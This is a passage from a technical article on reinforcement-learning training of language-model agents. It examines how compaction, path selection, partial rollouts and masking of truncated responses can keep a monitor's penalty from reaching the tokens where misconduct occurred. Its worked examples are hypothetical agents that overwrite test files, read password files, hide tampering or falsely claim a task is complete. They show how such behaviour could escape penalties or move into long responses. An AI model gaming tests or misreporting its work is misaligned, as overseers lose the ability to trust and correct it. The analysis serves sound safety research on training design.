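The masked summaries got shorter as training went on, while summaries in the loss got longer and more detailed. So masking did not preserve the original behaviour, and it left the reward with no direct control over how the behaviour changed. Among the weaker summaries, Li and colleagues found wrong diagnoses of failed tests and claims that a task was complete when it wasn't. A developer who wanted to penalise such claims would need the summary tokens in the loss. Z.ai has since used CompactionRL, which keeps those tokens in the loss, to train GLM-5.2, a model with 750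 billion parameters.

*AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO and a simpler rule. The agent can call for compaction whenever it has finished a stage of its work. The software starts a new segment wherever the beginning of the context has changed, and every segment of a run gets the same advantage. The command at token 12,000, the decision to compact, the summary and everything after it would all get the full advantage of −1.732.

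After supervised training on corrected examples, the agent solved 32.2% of SWE-bench Verified, and reinforcement learning raised this to 39.6%. The share of summaries that left out important facts about the task fell from 3.1% to 0.2%, according to a keyword search with some manual checks. The summaries improved even though the agent was rewarded only for passing the tests. No comparison run masked the summaries or earlier segments, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from keeping those tokens in the loss.

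### Counting each token once

CompactionRL carries the last two turns into the new context, so the same tokens appear at the end of one segment and near the start of the next. A mask that marked all the model's text as 1 would train the policy on these tokens twice, the second time in a different context from the one in which it sampled them.

WebCoder, from October 2026, prevents this with an *ownership mask*. Its software stores a run as a tree. Messages that several versions of the history share form the trunk, and each rewrite starts a new branch. Every path from the root to the end of a branch is a possible training sequence. If a token occurs on several of the chosen paths, the software assigns it to one of them, and the mask is

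M = (1 if the model generated the token and it is eligible for training) × (1 if this path owns it)

On every other path the token serves only as context.

A token can still drop out of the loss altogether, because the software keeps at most six paths per run. In one run it kept six out of 34. It always keeps the first and last paths and fills the other places with the paths that made the most measured progress on the website. If the agent did something harmful that didn't improve the website, such as reading a password file, the software may well discard that path. Its tokens then stay in the loss only if a later path that is kept still contains them, and after a compaction it usually won't.

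The length limit removes more tokens. The agent could read up to 116,736 tokens during a run, so a path of that length loses its oldest 51,200 tokens before training. A penalised act in those tokens gets no gradient unless another chosen path still includes it after truncation.

A token that stays in the loss can still be reinforced when it should be penalised. WebCoder adds an offset to each segment's advantage, based on how the website progressed, and the offsets average to zero over the run. Suppose a run has two equally long segments, with measured progress of 0 at the first segment's boundary and 0.9 at the second's. By Dou and colleagues' formula, the first segment gets an offset of about +0.45 and the second about −0.45. If a mild penalty gives the whole run an advantage of −0.4, the first segment's advantage becomes about +0.05, and training slightly reinforces any misbehaviour in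 it. If the run's advantage were −1.732, both segments' advantages would stay negative, because the offsets cannot be that large.

Dou and colleagues compared their method with a version that treated each run as one sequence and trained only on its first 65,536 tokens. That version averaged 54.9 on Vision2Web, a test of website building, compared with 62.4 for their method and 41.1 for the untrained model. The choice of tokens therefore affects ordinary performance too, though this version also removed compaction.

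### Do summaries need a gradient of their own?

Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue in *FoldAct* that keeping summaries in the loss isn't enough. Summaries that make up 10% of the tokens would supply only about 10% of the gradient, but a poor summary can ruin everything after it. FoldAct therefore computes separate losses for summary tokens and action tokens, each with its own mask and advantage.

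The argument is about a summary's share of the whole update. Individual summary tokens aren't weighted less, since under a shared advantage every token has the same loss coefficient. Splitting the loss also changes little by itself. Shao and colleagues' formula adds the two losses, so on fresh rollouts with equal advantages the gradient would be the same as before.

The separate reward makes the difference. A summary's reward is +0.2 if the agent used it and solved the task, and −0.2 if the agent wrote it with no information to summarise. The summary mask applies this penalty for making things up to the tokens of the made-up summary. Shao and colleagues did not test the separate losses on their own. Their main comparison tested a different addition, a loss that keeps the policy's predictions similar with and without the full history. Without that loss, training collapsed at step 173.

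FoldAct also skips half the turns at random to save computing time, because each turn after a summary has its own context and needs its own pass through the model. A training step took about 934 seconds, compared with 4,847 for training on full contexts. Skipping turns had little effect on accuracy, which was 46.1% against 45.7% on the web-search test WebWalker and 45.0% against 46.3% on GAIA, a set of questions for assistants with tools.

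Random skipping interferes with a penalty much less than the freeze rule does. A penalised act still gets a gradient in about half the runs that contain it, wherever in the run it occurred, so training still discourages the act, but less strongly on average. This depends on the selection being random. Shao and colleagues mention later turns as an example of what to select, and a preference for those would again exempt the agent's early acts.

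Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, start from the idea that a good summary should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. They compare how likely the agent's next actions are under the summary and under the full history. The difference gives two extra signals. Summary tokens get a higher advantage when the difference is small. Each action token after the compaction gets

log( probability given the full history / probability given the summary )

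so the update favours actions that the policy would also have taken with everything in view. The software multiplies both signals by a small weight and adds them to the ordinary GRPO advantage, which all action and summary tokens share.

With Qwen3.5-4B, the task reward alone gave 58.2% on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult web research, and 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Adding only the summary signal gave 56.7% and 47.9%, while adding only the action signal gave 60.3% and 47.1%. Adding both gave 62.8% and 51.1%. The summary signal alone made web research slightly worse, so these results don't support the view that summaries just need a stronger signal.

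RECAP's extra signals favour consistency, whether the behaviour is good or bad. If the full history would have led the policy to keep hiding its tampering, they favour a summary that leads it to do the same. In practice, a clear penalty should outweigh them. Jiang and colleagues used weights of 0.1 and 0.03, and even at 0.1 an extra signal would have to reach +17.3 to cancel an advantage of −1.732.

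### Runs that continue after a weight update

A long run can also lose tokens from the loss when its history has not been rewritten. Agent tasks take very different amounts of time, and waiting for the slowest would leave hardware idle, so many systems use *partial rollouts*. *APRIL* (2025) stops unfinished rollouts, stores them and resumes them in the next round of training. *MOLT* (2026), a framework for training agents, briefly pauses generation, loads the new weights and continues each unfinished run from where it stopped. One run can then contain text from several versions of the policy.

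A policy update partway through a run is easier to handle than compaction, because the context still contains the words that the policy read. The correction requires only the probability that each token had when the policy sampled it. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes a system that stores these probabilities with each stretch of text and uses them in the probability ratio. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, starts a new segment at every change of version for the same reason. It calls the result an approximation, because the ratio corrects each token separately and ignores how the older policy shaped the rest of the run. OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout*, the manual for another open-source framework, advises users to combine partial rollouts with a correction for old data.

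With such a ratio, a penalty can still act on text from an older version of the policy, but some systems mask that text instead. *DORA* (2026) lists gradient masking among the corrections that partial-rollout systems apply. Slime, the open-source framework that Li and colleagues used for CompactionRL, has an option called `mask-offpolicy-in-partial-rollout` that restricts training to the tokens that the current policy generated.

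If a weight update arrives at token 30,000 of the example run, this option removes the command at token 12,000 from the loss, even if the context window was large enough to hold the whole run. If a run spans several updates, only the tokens after the last update stay in the loss. Short runs usually finish between updates and are unaffected, so the option mostly removes an agent's early actions in long tasks.

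DORA avoids the problem by using one version of the policy to generate each run from start to finish, although that version may be several updates old by the time the run is used for training.

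## What happens to a penalty when a response is cut off at the length limit?

A response is truncated when it reaches the generation limit before the model ends it. If the training software scores truncated responses as failures, a penalty for misconduct still acts on their tokens as usual. If the software masks them, a practice known as *overlong filtering*, the penalty has no direct effect on their tokens. A behaviour that occurs mostly in long responses could then go mostly unpenalised.

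### Why a cut-off response is hard to grade

If a response to a mathematics problem stops at 8,000 tokens without a final answer, a grader has nothing to check. The model usually gets the same low reward whether it was one line from the solution or nowhere near it. *DAPO* (2025), a ByteDance paper on training reasoning models, objects that this can penalise sound reasoning merely for being long.

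Agents have the same problem. In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) train agents to repair scientific software. An agent can stop because it has finished the repair, run out of turns or run out of tokens, and only the first ending shows whether the repair worked. Geng and colleagues argue that the tokens before a cutoff should get no gradient, because the cutoff doesn't show whether they were useful.

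This argument is reasonable for correctness, but it doesn't apply to conduct. If an agent overwrites the test file at token 300 and hits the limit at token 8,000, a monitor can still detect this from the command and its result. Some judgements do depend on the missing ending, where the model might have corrected a false statement or told the user about a risk. But when the misconduct is complete before the cutoff, truncation is no reason to withhold the penalty.

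A truncated response can sometimes earn partial credit for correctness. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) put three mathematics problems in one prompt, limit the response to 8,000 tokens, and give credit for every correct answer completed before the cutoff. If four responses all hit the limit, after 0, 1, 2 and 1 correct answers, their accuracy rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so the advantages are −1/3, 0, +1/3 and 0. Yang and colleagues point out that this works only if the software keeps truncated responses in the loss. The same condition applies to penalties from a monitor that checks truncated responses for misconduct.

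### Failure, filtering or a gradual length penalty

The simplest option is to score a truncated response as a failure. In DAPO's basic reward, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1, including a response with no answer. Every token stays in the loss, so an additional penalty for misconduct applies to all of them.

DAPO also describes overlong filtering, which masks the loss on truncated responses. In NVIDIA's software and in ScienceIDE, the masked response still counts towards the group's baseline, but implementations differ on this. Geng and colleagues apply the mask when an agent runs out of turns or tokens, but not when the infrastructure times out or the grader makes an error.

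Filtering can also remove a single response from the middle of a longer run. *Witness* (2026), a paper on agents that solve interactive puzzles, excludes a response from the loss if it hits the output limit but lets the episode continue. Because the episode earns a reward at the end, the argument for filtering that nobody can judge the outcome is weaker. Training would still not directly discourage misconduct in the truncated response.

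DAPO's third option, *soft overlong punishment*, changes the reward and leaves the mask alone. It adds a length term to the correctness reward:

- R_length = 0, if |y| ≤ L_max − L_cache
- R_length = ((L_max − L_cache) − |y|) / L_cache, if L_max − L_cache < |y| ≤ L_max
- R_length = −1, if |y| > L_max

Here |y| is the length of the response in tokens, L_max is the generation limit, and L_cache is the width of the zone in which the punishment grows. DAPO uses a limit of 20,480 tokens and a zone of 4,096, so the punishment starts after 16,384 tokens. A correct response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the zone and earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. One that reaches the limit without an answer earns −1 − 1 = −2. If it also contains misconduct with a 1-point penalty, it earns −3, so the conduct penalty still distinguishes it from a truncated response without misconduct.

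The blogger kalomaze argues in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* that filtering and soft punishment (the length penalty) work quite differently. The length penalty makes a short correct response score higher than a long correct one, which gives the policy a reason to be brief, while filtering only removes responses that hit the limit. The post responds to the documentation of verl, an open-source training framework, which says that most DAPO experiments left out filtering because it "somehow" overlapped with the length penalty. A developer could use both and hope that the length penalty makes truncation so rare that the mask hardly matters, but kalomaze notes that the penalty may be too weak for this and that many implementations of DAPO leave the penalty out.

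A length penalty also has drawbacks. Geng and colleagues switched it off because long responses in their tasks mostly reflect a defect that is hard to find and repair. In one run they audited, the penalty had applied to 28% of samples, and 119 of the 142 affected samples had already failed.

A developer can also estimate what the unfinished response was worth. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026), which trains search agents, bases this estimate on how much useful information the agent had gathered before the cutoff. The estimate replaces a reward of zero, so a developer could subtract a conduct penalty from it in the usual way.

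### How masking changes the push to finish

Let p be the chance that a response to a given prompt is truncated, m₀ the mean reward of finished responses and m₁ the mean reward of truncated ones. The expected reward is

J = (1 − p) · m₀ + p · m₁

All three quantities depend on the policy's weights, so the product rule gives

∇J = (1 − p) · ∇m₀ + p · ∇m₁ + (m₀ − m₁) · ∇(1 − p)

When truncated responses stay in the loss, the update has three terms. The first improves the responses that finish, the second improves those that don't, and the third changes how often the policy finishes, with strength m₀ − m₁.

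With overlong filtering, only finished responses contribute. Each contributes (R − b) · ∇log π, where R is its reward and b is the baseline. Averaged over all samples, with zeros for the truncated ones, this comes to

∇[(1 − p) · m₀] − b · ∇(1 − p) = (1 − p) · ∇m₀ + (m₀ − b) · ∇(1 − p)

The push towards finishing now has strength m₀ − b, so it depends on which responses the software used for the baseline.

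Suppose a fraction p of responses is truncated, with mean reward m₁, and the rest have mean reward m₀. If the trainer masks truncated responses *after* computing the baseline b, then b is the mean over all responses, (1 − p) · m₀ + p · m₁, and the remaining responses have an average advantage of m₀ − b = p · (m₀ − m₁). If it removes them *before* computing the baseline, b equals m₀ and the average advantage is zero.

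The table gives the strength for finished responses that earn 0.6 on average and truncated ones that earn 0.

| Treatment of truncated responses | Strength of the push to finish | With p = 0.40 | With p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in the loss | m₀ − m₁ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Masked after the baseline | p · (m₀ − m₁) | 0.24 | 0.012 |
| Masked before the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masking after the baseline therefore keeps 40% of the push when truncation is common and 2% when it is rare. The remaining push comes entirely from the low rewards of the truncated responses, which lower the baseline so that finished responses score above it on average.

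The derivation assumes a group large enough for its mean to match the true mean, and it leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Geng and colleagues also leave it out in practice. Most of their groups have rewards that are nearly all 0 or nearly all 1, and dividing by a small standard deviation would give an isolated success an outsized advantage.

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, reach the same result for PPO, where a second network, the critic, supplies the baseline. If truncated responses are left out of the training of both the policy and the critic, the critic learns the mean reward of finished responses only. The policy then maximises its mean reward over finished responses, with no direct incentive to finish. Training the critic on all responses restores such an incentive, provided finished responses receive higher rewards than truncated ones. Zhou and colleagues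 prove this by treating a whole response as one action, and they warn that the result may not hold exactly when the critic makes a separate prediction at every token.

One of kalomaze's criticisms is that masking after computing the baseline is biased, because the excluded responses still affect the advantages of the others. The bias is real, but it is also the only thing still training the model to finish its responses. Masking before computing the baseline would remove both the bias and that training signal.

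### The factor that a conduct penalty adds

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, explain the case for masking with a simpler version of the objective. They train models on mathematics and code, and a truncated response always earns 0. With m₁ = 0, the expected reward for a prompt becomes a product:

J = (chance of finishing) × (accuracy of finished responses)

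If the policy finishes 60% of its responses and gets 60% of those right, J is 0.36. Increasing either rate to 90% while the other stays the same raises J to 0.54. The policy may finish more often just by writing shorter responses. He et al. considered masks to direct training towards accuracy instead. They tested both kinds but used neither in their final recipe.

The product doesn't account for conduct, because it is based on the assumption that all truncated responses earn the same reward. Once some of them lose reward for misconduct, m₁ depends on how often the policy misbehaves in truncated responses. The term p · ∇m₁ is then the part of the update that discourages this misbehaviour, and both kinds of mask remove this term.

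If the software masks truncated responses after computing the baseline, m₁ affects the policy gradient only through the term p · (m₀ − m₁). In the example with p = 0.40, if the monitor's penalties lower m₁ from 0 to −0.2, the push to finish rises from 0.24 to 0.32. The policy gets a stronger incentive to finish its responses, but no direct incentive to stop overwriting tests in the ones it doesn't finish. If the software masks before computing the baseline, penalties in truncated responses have no effect on the policy gradient.

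When every response in a group is truncated, masking them weakens training on conduct without improving training on correctness. If none of the responses has an answer, they all get the same correctness reward, so scoring them as failures cannot unfairly favour one over another. If one of four also loses a point for misconduct, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1, and the advantages before any division are +0.25 for three responses and −0.75 for the penalised one. These advantages come entirely from the misconduct penalty, and masking the responses would remove them from the gradient.

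### When eight of ten offences are in truncated responses

A length mask can keep a behaviour from being penalised even if the behaviour takes only a few tokens. Suppose an agent overwrites the tests only after many failed attempts to fix a bug, when it is close to the limit. Of 100 responses to one prompt, 40 are truncated and 10 overwrite the tests, and 8 of those 10 are truncated. For simplicity, every finished response gets 1 for the task, every truncated response gets 0, and overwriting the tests subtracts 1 point. The mean reward is 0.5.

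| Type of response | Number | Reward | Advantage | Advantage after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, leaves the tests alone | 58 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Finished, overwrites the tests | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Truncated, leaves the tests alone | 32 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Truncated, overwrites the tests | 8 | −1 | −1.5 | 0 |

The monitor catches all ten responses, but only two contribute a penalty to the update. *Coverage*, the share of penalised-span tokens that received a negative loss coefficient, is 20% if the commands are equally long. The penalty is weakened by more than that figure suggests, because the eight truncated responses had the most negative advantages. The mask reduces the total size of the negative advantages from 2 × 0.5 + 8 × 1.5 = 13 to 1.

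The mask could also move the behaviour into long responses. After overwriting the tests, the agent finishes in 20% of cases and reaches the length limit in 80%. Without a mask, finishing gives an advantage of −0.5 and running on gives −1.5, so training favours finishing. With the mask, running on gives 0, which is better than −0.5, so the policy can avoid the penalty by continuing until it is cut off.

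The push on a two-way choice is the product of the two probabilities times the difference in advantage, as in the earlier example of the two disk-cleaning commands. Here the push towards finishing is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.0 = +0.16 without a mask and 0.2 × 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.08 with one. If the software masks before computing the baseline, the mean over finished responses is 58/60, or 0.967. A finished response that overwrote the tests then has an advantage of −0.967, which makes the push −0.155, almost twice as strong in the wrong direction.

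This can happen without the policy planning it. The penalty applies to every token of a finished response, including the one that ends it. Training therefore makes the policy less likely to end a response after overwriting the tests, and responses that run to the length limit get no penalty to offset this.

Other effects could outweigh this one. When the mask is applied after the baseline, the 58 honest finished responses all have a positive advantage, which encourages finishing in general. Penalising the two commands may also make the same command less likely in long responses, since the policy uses the same weights for both. These indirect effects are least likely to help if the policy behaves differently near the limit than it does earlier. A later section discusses how far they go.

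The shift of penalised behaviour into long responses is a prediction. No known published experiment has penalised a behaviour unrelated to length, masked truncated responses and then measured where the behaviour survived. The closest evidence concerns repetition, which itself makes responses longer. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) suggests that repetitive responses persisted under overlong filtering because they received no negative feedback.

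Testing the prediction would require separate rates for finished and truncated responses. In the example, 2 of the 60 finished responses (3.3%) and 8 of the 40 truncated ones (20%) overwrite the tests. If training removed the behaviour from finished responses and changed nothing else, a developer who looked only at those would see the rate fall to zero, while the rate across all responses would fall only from 10% to 8%.

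*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a study of where reasoning models get the habit of writing "Wait", compares a verbal marker's rate among finished responses with its rate among all responses. In a control experiment, the researchers planted the marker in a model by fine-tuning and then applied reinforcement learning with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. The share of responses truncated was 23.3% at the start and 18.6% after 400 steps. By then the marker's rate had fallen to 0.0003 times its starting value by both measures, so the marker had not moved into the truncated responses. This comparison can be used to look for such a shift, but the experiment gives little evidence on whether masking causes one, because it didn't compare training with and without a truncation mask.

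### Masking the correctness reward and keeping the conduct penalty

The argument for filtering applies only to correctness, so the mask could apply only to correctness too. The software would compute one advantage for the task and another for conduct, and drop the first when a response is truncated:

Aᵢ = fᵢ · Aᵢ(task) + Aᵢ(conduct)

where fᵢ is 0 for a truncated response and 1 for a finished one. An ordinary loss mask cannot do this, because it multiplies the sum of the two advantages. The software has to keep them apart until it has applied fᵢ, and it has to leave the loss mask at 1 for the tokens that the policy sampled.

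In this example, each response in a group of four gets a task reward of 1 for fixing the bug and 0 otherwise, and a conduct reward of −1 if it overwrites the tests. In the last column, the task baseline is the mean over the two finished responses, 0.5, and the conduct baseline is the mean over all four, −0.25. Overlong filtering here masks truncated responses after the baseline is computed, and none of the columns include division by the standard deviation.

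| Response | Scored as failure | Overlong filtering | Masking by component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, finished, fixes the bug | +1 | +1 | 0.5 + 0.25 = +0.75 |
| 2, finished, doesn't fix it | 0 | 0 | −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25 |
| 3, truncated, honest | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.25 = +0.25 |
| 4, truncated, overwrites the tests | −1 | 0 | 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 |

Response 4 keeps a clearly negative advantage, all of it from misconduct. Response 3 gets +0.25 because it contains less misconduct than response 4, and would get 0 if no response in the group contained any. The advantages of the two truncated responses still sum to a negative number, so the conduct component encourages finishing when truncated responses contain more misconduct than finished ones.

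The task component no longer encourages finishing, because its mask is applied before its baseline is computed. A developer who worries about runaway length could add soft overlong punishment as a third, unmasked component. The conduct advantage would also apply to everything the agent wrote between overwriting the tests and reaching the limit. Yang and colleagues mention the same drawback for rewards earned early in a truncated response, because applying them to an unfinished ending adds noise. Applying the conduct advantage only to the penalised span would avoid this, if the monitor can locate the span reliably.

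No known published training run masks by reward component in this way. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest method, MicroCoder-GRPO, which is for coding models. If a truncated response is not known to be incorrect and does not end in repetition, the method sets its advantage to zero with a chosen probability. Because the method masks whole responses rather than individual rewards, a truncated response that ends in a loop keeps its entire negative advantage, including the part for failing the task.

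The same rule would work for other misconduct. The software could mask truncated responses by default, except those a monitor has flagged. In the group of four, response 4 would then get −1 instead of the −0.75 it gets with masking by component, and response 3 would get 0. This is easier to implement than masking by component, but it also penalises the flagged response for not finishing. That drawback seems small when the misconduct is clear.

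Both approaches depend on detecting the fault. MicroCoder-GRPO's test for repetition compares the last 128 tokens with the 128 before them. If the comparison is exact, it catches a 64-token loop but misses a 100-token one, because 128 is not a multiple of 100 and the two stretches therefore start at different points in the loop. *rStar2-Agent* reports that undesirable repetition is hard to tell from legitimate reasoning. A command that overwrites a test file is easier to recognise, so masking by component would probably work better for it than for vaguer faults such as rambling.

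## What have experiments with masked truncated responses found?

Masking truncated responses has often raised accuracy when the length limit was short, but has mostly not helped when it was long. In several experiments it also made responses longer. These studies measured length and accuracy, mostly in mathematics and code, but none tracked a penalised form of misconduct, so they give only indirect evidence on whether misconduct survives in masked responses.

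### A mask that made truncation more common

He and colleagues provide the clearest comparison. Their main run, which produced the model Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, started with a limit of 8K (about 8,000) tokens, and about 40% of responses hit it. Over the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose mainly because fewer responses were truncated. Accuracy among finished responses fell sharply over the same steps and then recovered slowly. The early gains therefore came from shorter responses rather than better reasoning, and He and colleagues tested whether masking truncated responses would change that.

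Three runs trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, with the same 8K-token limit and 16 responses per prompt. The runs differed only in how they treated truncated responses.

| Truncated responses | Share of responses truncated | Accuracy of finished responses | Overall accuracy in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | Fell | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Masked after the baseline | Fell less | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
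| Masked before the baseline | Rose steadily | Rose | Fell |

He et al. say the last row looks like reward hacking, in which a policy improves its score without doing what its developers wanted. As derived earlier, masking before the baseline removes the incentive to finish, so there was no reason to expect truncation to fall.

Truncation could even rise. Suppose 60 of 100 responses finish and 36 of those are right, so accuracy is 60% of finished responses. If 20 of the 24 wrong responses ran on to the limit instead, accuracy would rise to 90% (36 of 40), but the policy would have solved no more problems. Training favours this change, as it did for the agent that overwrote the tests in the previous section, because running on to the limit replaces a negative advantage with zero. In the real run, overall accuracy fell, so the policy must also have lost some correct answers.

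He and colleagues tested the three models with a 32K limit, where truncation is rare, and all three had the same accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that the version that masked truncated responses before computing the baseline gained nothing because its effective batch shrank as more responses were truncated. Scoring truncated responses as failures did no lasting harm. In the main run, this scoring cut the average response on AIME 2024 from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at similar accuracy, and both length and accuracy grew again once later stages raised the limit.

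These experiments masked truncated responses by setting their advantage to zero. According to the experiments' formulas, the masked tokens still counted in the normaliser and still received a gradient from an entropy term, which keeps the policy's outputs varied. A loss mask of 0 would usually remove both effects. The difference hardly matters for a penalty, because the entropy term doesn't depend on the reward.

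### From 8K to 32K tokens

*DAPO* reports a clear gain from filtering at a fairly long limit of 20,480 tokens. Plain GRPO, which scored truncated responses as failures, brought Qwen2.5-32B to 30% on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. Overlong filtering raised this to 36%. A looser clipping bound and a gradual length penalty added five more points, and the complete method reached 50%. However, according to the verl documentation that kalomaze quotes, the best run did not use filtering.

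In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in stages with response limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens, and ran each stage with and without filtering. At 8K, where about 30% of responses hit the limit at first, filtering helped noticeably. The gain was smaller at 16K and almost gone at 24K. At 32K, the model trained without filtering did better on every test, as the table shows. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and the table's figures are all percentages.

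| Test | Filtered, tested at 32K | Unfiltered, tested at 32K | Filtered, tested at 64K | Unfiltered, tested at 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

Some of these differences are small. Liu, Yang and colleagues put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at about 0.7 points, so a gap of 1.2 between two models could be chance. The gap of about 3 points on LiveCodeBench v6 is harder to attribute to chance.

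They attribute the result to brevity, because the unfiltered model used fewer tokens and so fitted more of its answers within the 32K limit. Brevity can't be the whole explanation, since the unfiltered model was still ahead when both had a 64K limit. The 64K result also goes against an earlier claim by the developers of DeepCoder, a coding model, that filtering helps a model use longer limits.

Every stage after the first started from a model trained with filtering. The 32K comparison therefore shows the effect of switching the filter off late in training, but not how a model would perform if trained without it from the start.

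Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, found a similar pattern with Qwen3-8B and its base version, the model before instruction training. Filtering helped substantially at 8K and much less at 20K. At 20K, the models trained with filtering wrote longer responses than those trained without it, which is consistent with weaker pressure to finish. At 8K, the paper reports that filtering made responses shorter.

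The 8K result is odd because He and colleagues saw the opposite at the same limit, and the expected update gives no reason why removing truncated responses should encourage brevity more than punishing them does. Liu, Liu and colleagues reason that a strict mask gives the model an incentive to be concise, but a masked response contributes no gradient, so it can't supply that incentive directly. The result could be an accident of the data. If the correct responses left after masking happen to be short, reinforcing them makes the policy's responses shorter. kalomaze also allows for this but stresses that the method doesn't guarantee it.

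### Unfinished reasoning and endless loops

A truncated response can be a sound proof cut off halfway, or one sentence repeated until it reaches the length limit. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that truncated responses were more often repetitive or unable to end at a 20K limit than at an 8K limit, where more of them were ordinary reasoning that needed more tokens.

A mask exempts both unfinished reasoning and loops from the low reward. That may be fair for unfinished reasoning, but a loop should get the low reward. *DAPO* notes that very long responses often contain gibberish and repeated words. It gives this as a reason for weighting all tokens equally, so that long responses are penalised strongly enough. Overlong filtering removes that penalty from responses that reach the length limit, where loops are most likely to end up.

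The evidence conflicts on whether filtering out truncated responses makes loops more common. rStar2-Agent's developers suspected that filtering let repetition persist. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B with and without the filter. Without it, repetitive responses that never ended made up a growing share of the truncated ones. With it, that share dropped and stayed low. They conclude that the policy had become better at telling a complete response from an interrupted one.

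This measure is a share of truncated responses, so it can fall even if the policy loops just as often. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses are truncated and 10 of those are loops, a share of 50%. If filtering makes the policy write longer responses, 40 might be truncated, still with 10 loops among them, and the share would fall to 25%. Since filtering did lengthen responses at 20K, at least for the base model, the rate of loops among *all* responses would be more useful.

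The same applies to any masked misconduct. A developer who tracks the share of truncated responses that contain test tampering could see it fall just because honest responses have become longer and more of them are truncated.

### Masking only some truncated responses

With MicroCoder-GRPO, Li and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of filtering without exempting loops and wrong answers from penalty. The method masks only some truncated responses, chosen at random, and never masks one that is known to be wrong or ends in repetition.

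They compared this conditional mask at several masking rates with no masking and complete masking on coding problems. By default, they used Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a response limit of 8K tokens. With more masking, responses grew faster, ended closer to the limit, and lost variety faster. Under complete masking, accuracy peaked early and then declined. At lower rates, it rose more slowly but reached a higher peak. Final accuracy was higher with the conditional mask than with either no masking or complete masking.

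Masking a random 30% of truncated responses made responses grow about as fast as masking all of them. This is useful to a developer who wants long reasoning and also wants to penalise misconduct, because a penalty still acts on the other 70%. Over many samples, it should still discourage the misconduct, though somewhat less strongly.

The final scores are harder to attribute to the mask. The table gives the percentage of LiveCodeBench v6 problems solved after training with a 4K limit. "DAPO" here includes only two of that method's changes, the looser clipping bound and the removal of the KL term.

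| Model and test limit | GRPO | DAPO | MicroCoder-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4K | 19.3 | 20.4 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8K | 19.3 | 20.4 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, 4K | 35.6 | 35.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, 8K | 36.3 | 36.3 | 38.7 |

MicroCoder-GRPO also sets the sampling temperature (how random the generation is) according to how varied the model's responses are, so its gains over DAPO could come from the mask, the temperature or both. The gains are a little larger when the model is allowed longer responses in testing than in training, as one would expect if the mask had preserved longer reasoning.

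### When the mask takes most of the batch

Filtering relies on truncation being fairly rare. Verma describes a run in which a large fraction of the responses were legitimately long and regularly hit the length limit. The setting `mask_truncated_completions`, which guides commonly recommend, was on, so the mask discarded most of the batch. Reward went flat, and the loss curve didn't show why.

Verma's explanation is that so few responses survived in each group that their rewards were often identical. Suppose a finished response is right with probability 0.6. Among eight finished responses, the chance that all get the same reward is 0.6⁸ + 0.4⁸, or about 2%. If the mask leaves only two, the chance is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, so about half the groups provide no learning signal. This calculation applies if the software masks responses before computing the baseline. If it masked them afterwards, two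 correct survivors would still get a positive advantage because their rewards would be higher than those of the truncated failures, but the update would use very little text.

Verma gives no model name or figures for this run, so it is more a warning than a measurement. The fix was to raise the length limit so that good responses could finish. Verma also advises developers to log what fraction of the batch each such setting removes. For a penalty, the relevant figure is the fraction of *penalised* responses removed, which can be much higher than the fraction of the whole batch.

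The choice of normaliser affects how easy such a failure is to notice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which still presents complete masking as a standard part of DAPO, divides the loss by the number of tokens in finished responses only. If truncated responses contain 80% of the tokens, each remaining token gets five times the weight it would have if the loss were divided by all tokens. The update doesn't shrink to match the lost data, so a developer who monitors only the size of the gradient might not notice that the mask has removed most of the batch.

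### A negative reward with no tokens to act on

In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching the web. Between 10% and 15% of rollouts ended without a valid answer because they ran out of tokens or used up their eight tool-calling turns. Zeng and colleagues call these void trajectories, citing *SimpleTIR*, an earlier paper on training models to reason with tools. They give each void trajectory a reward of −0.2 and include it in the group's baseline, then mask all its tokens.

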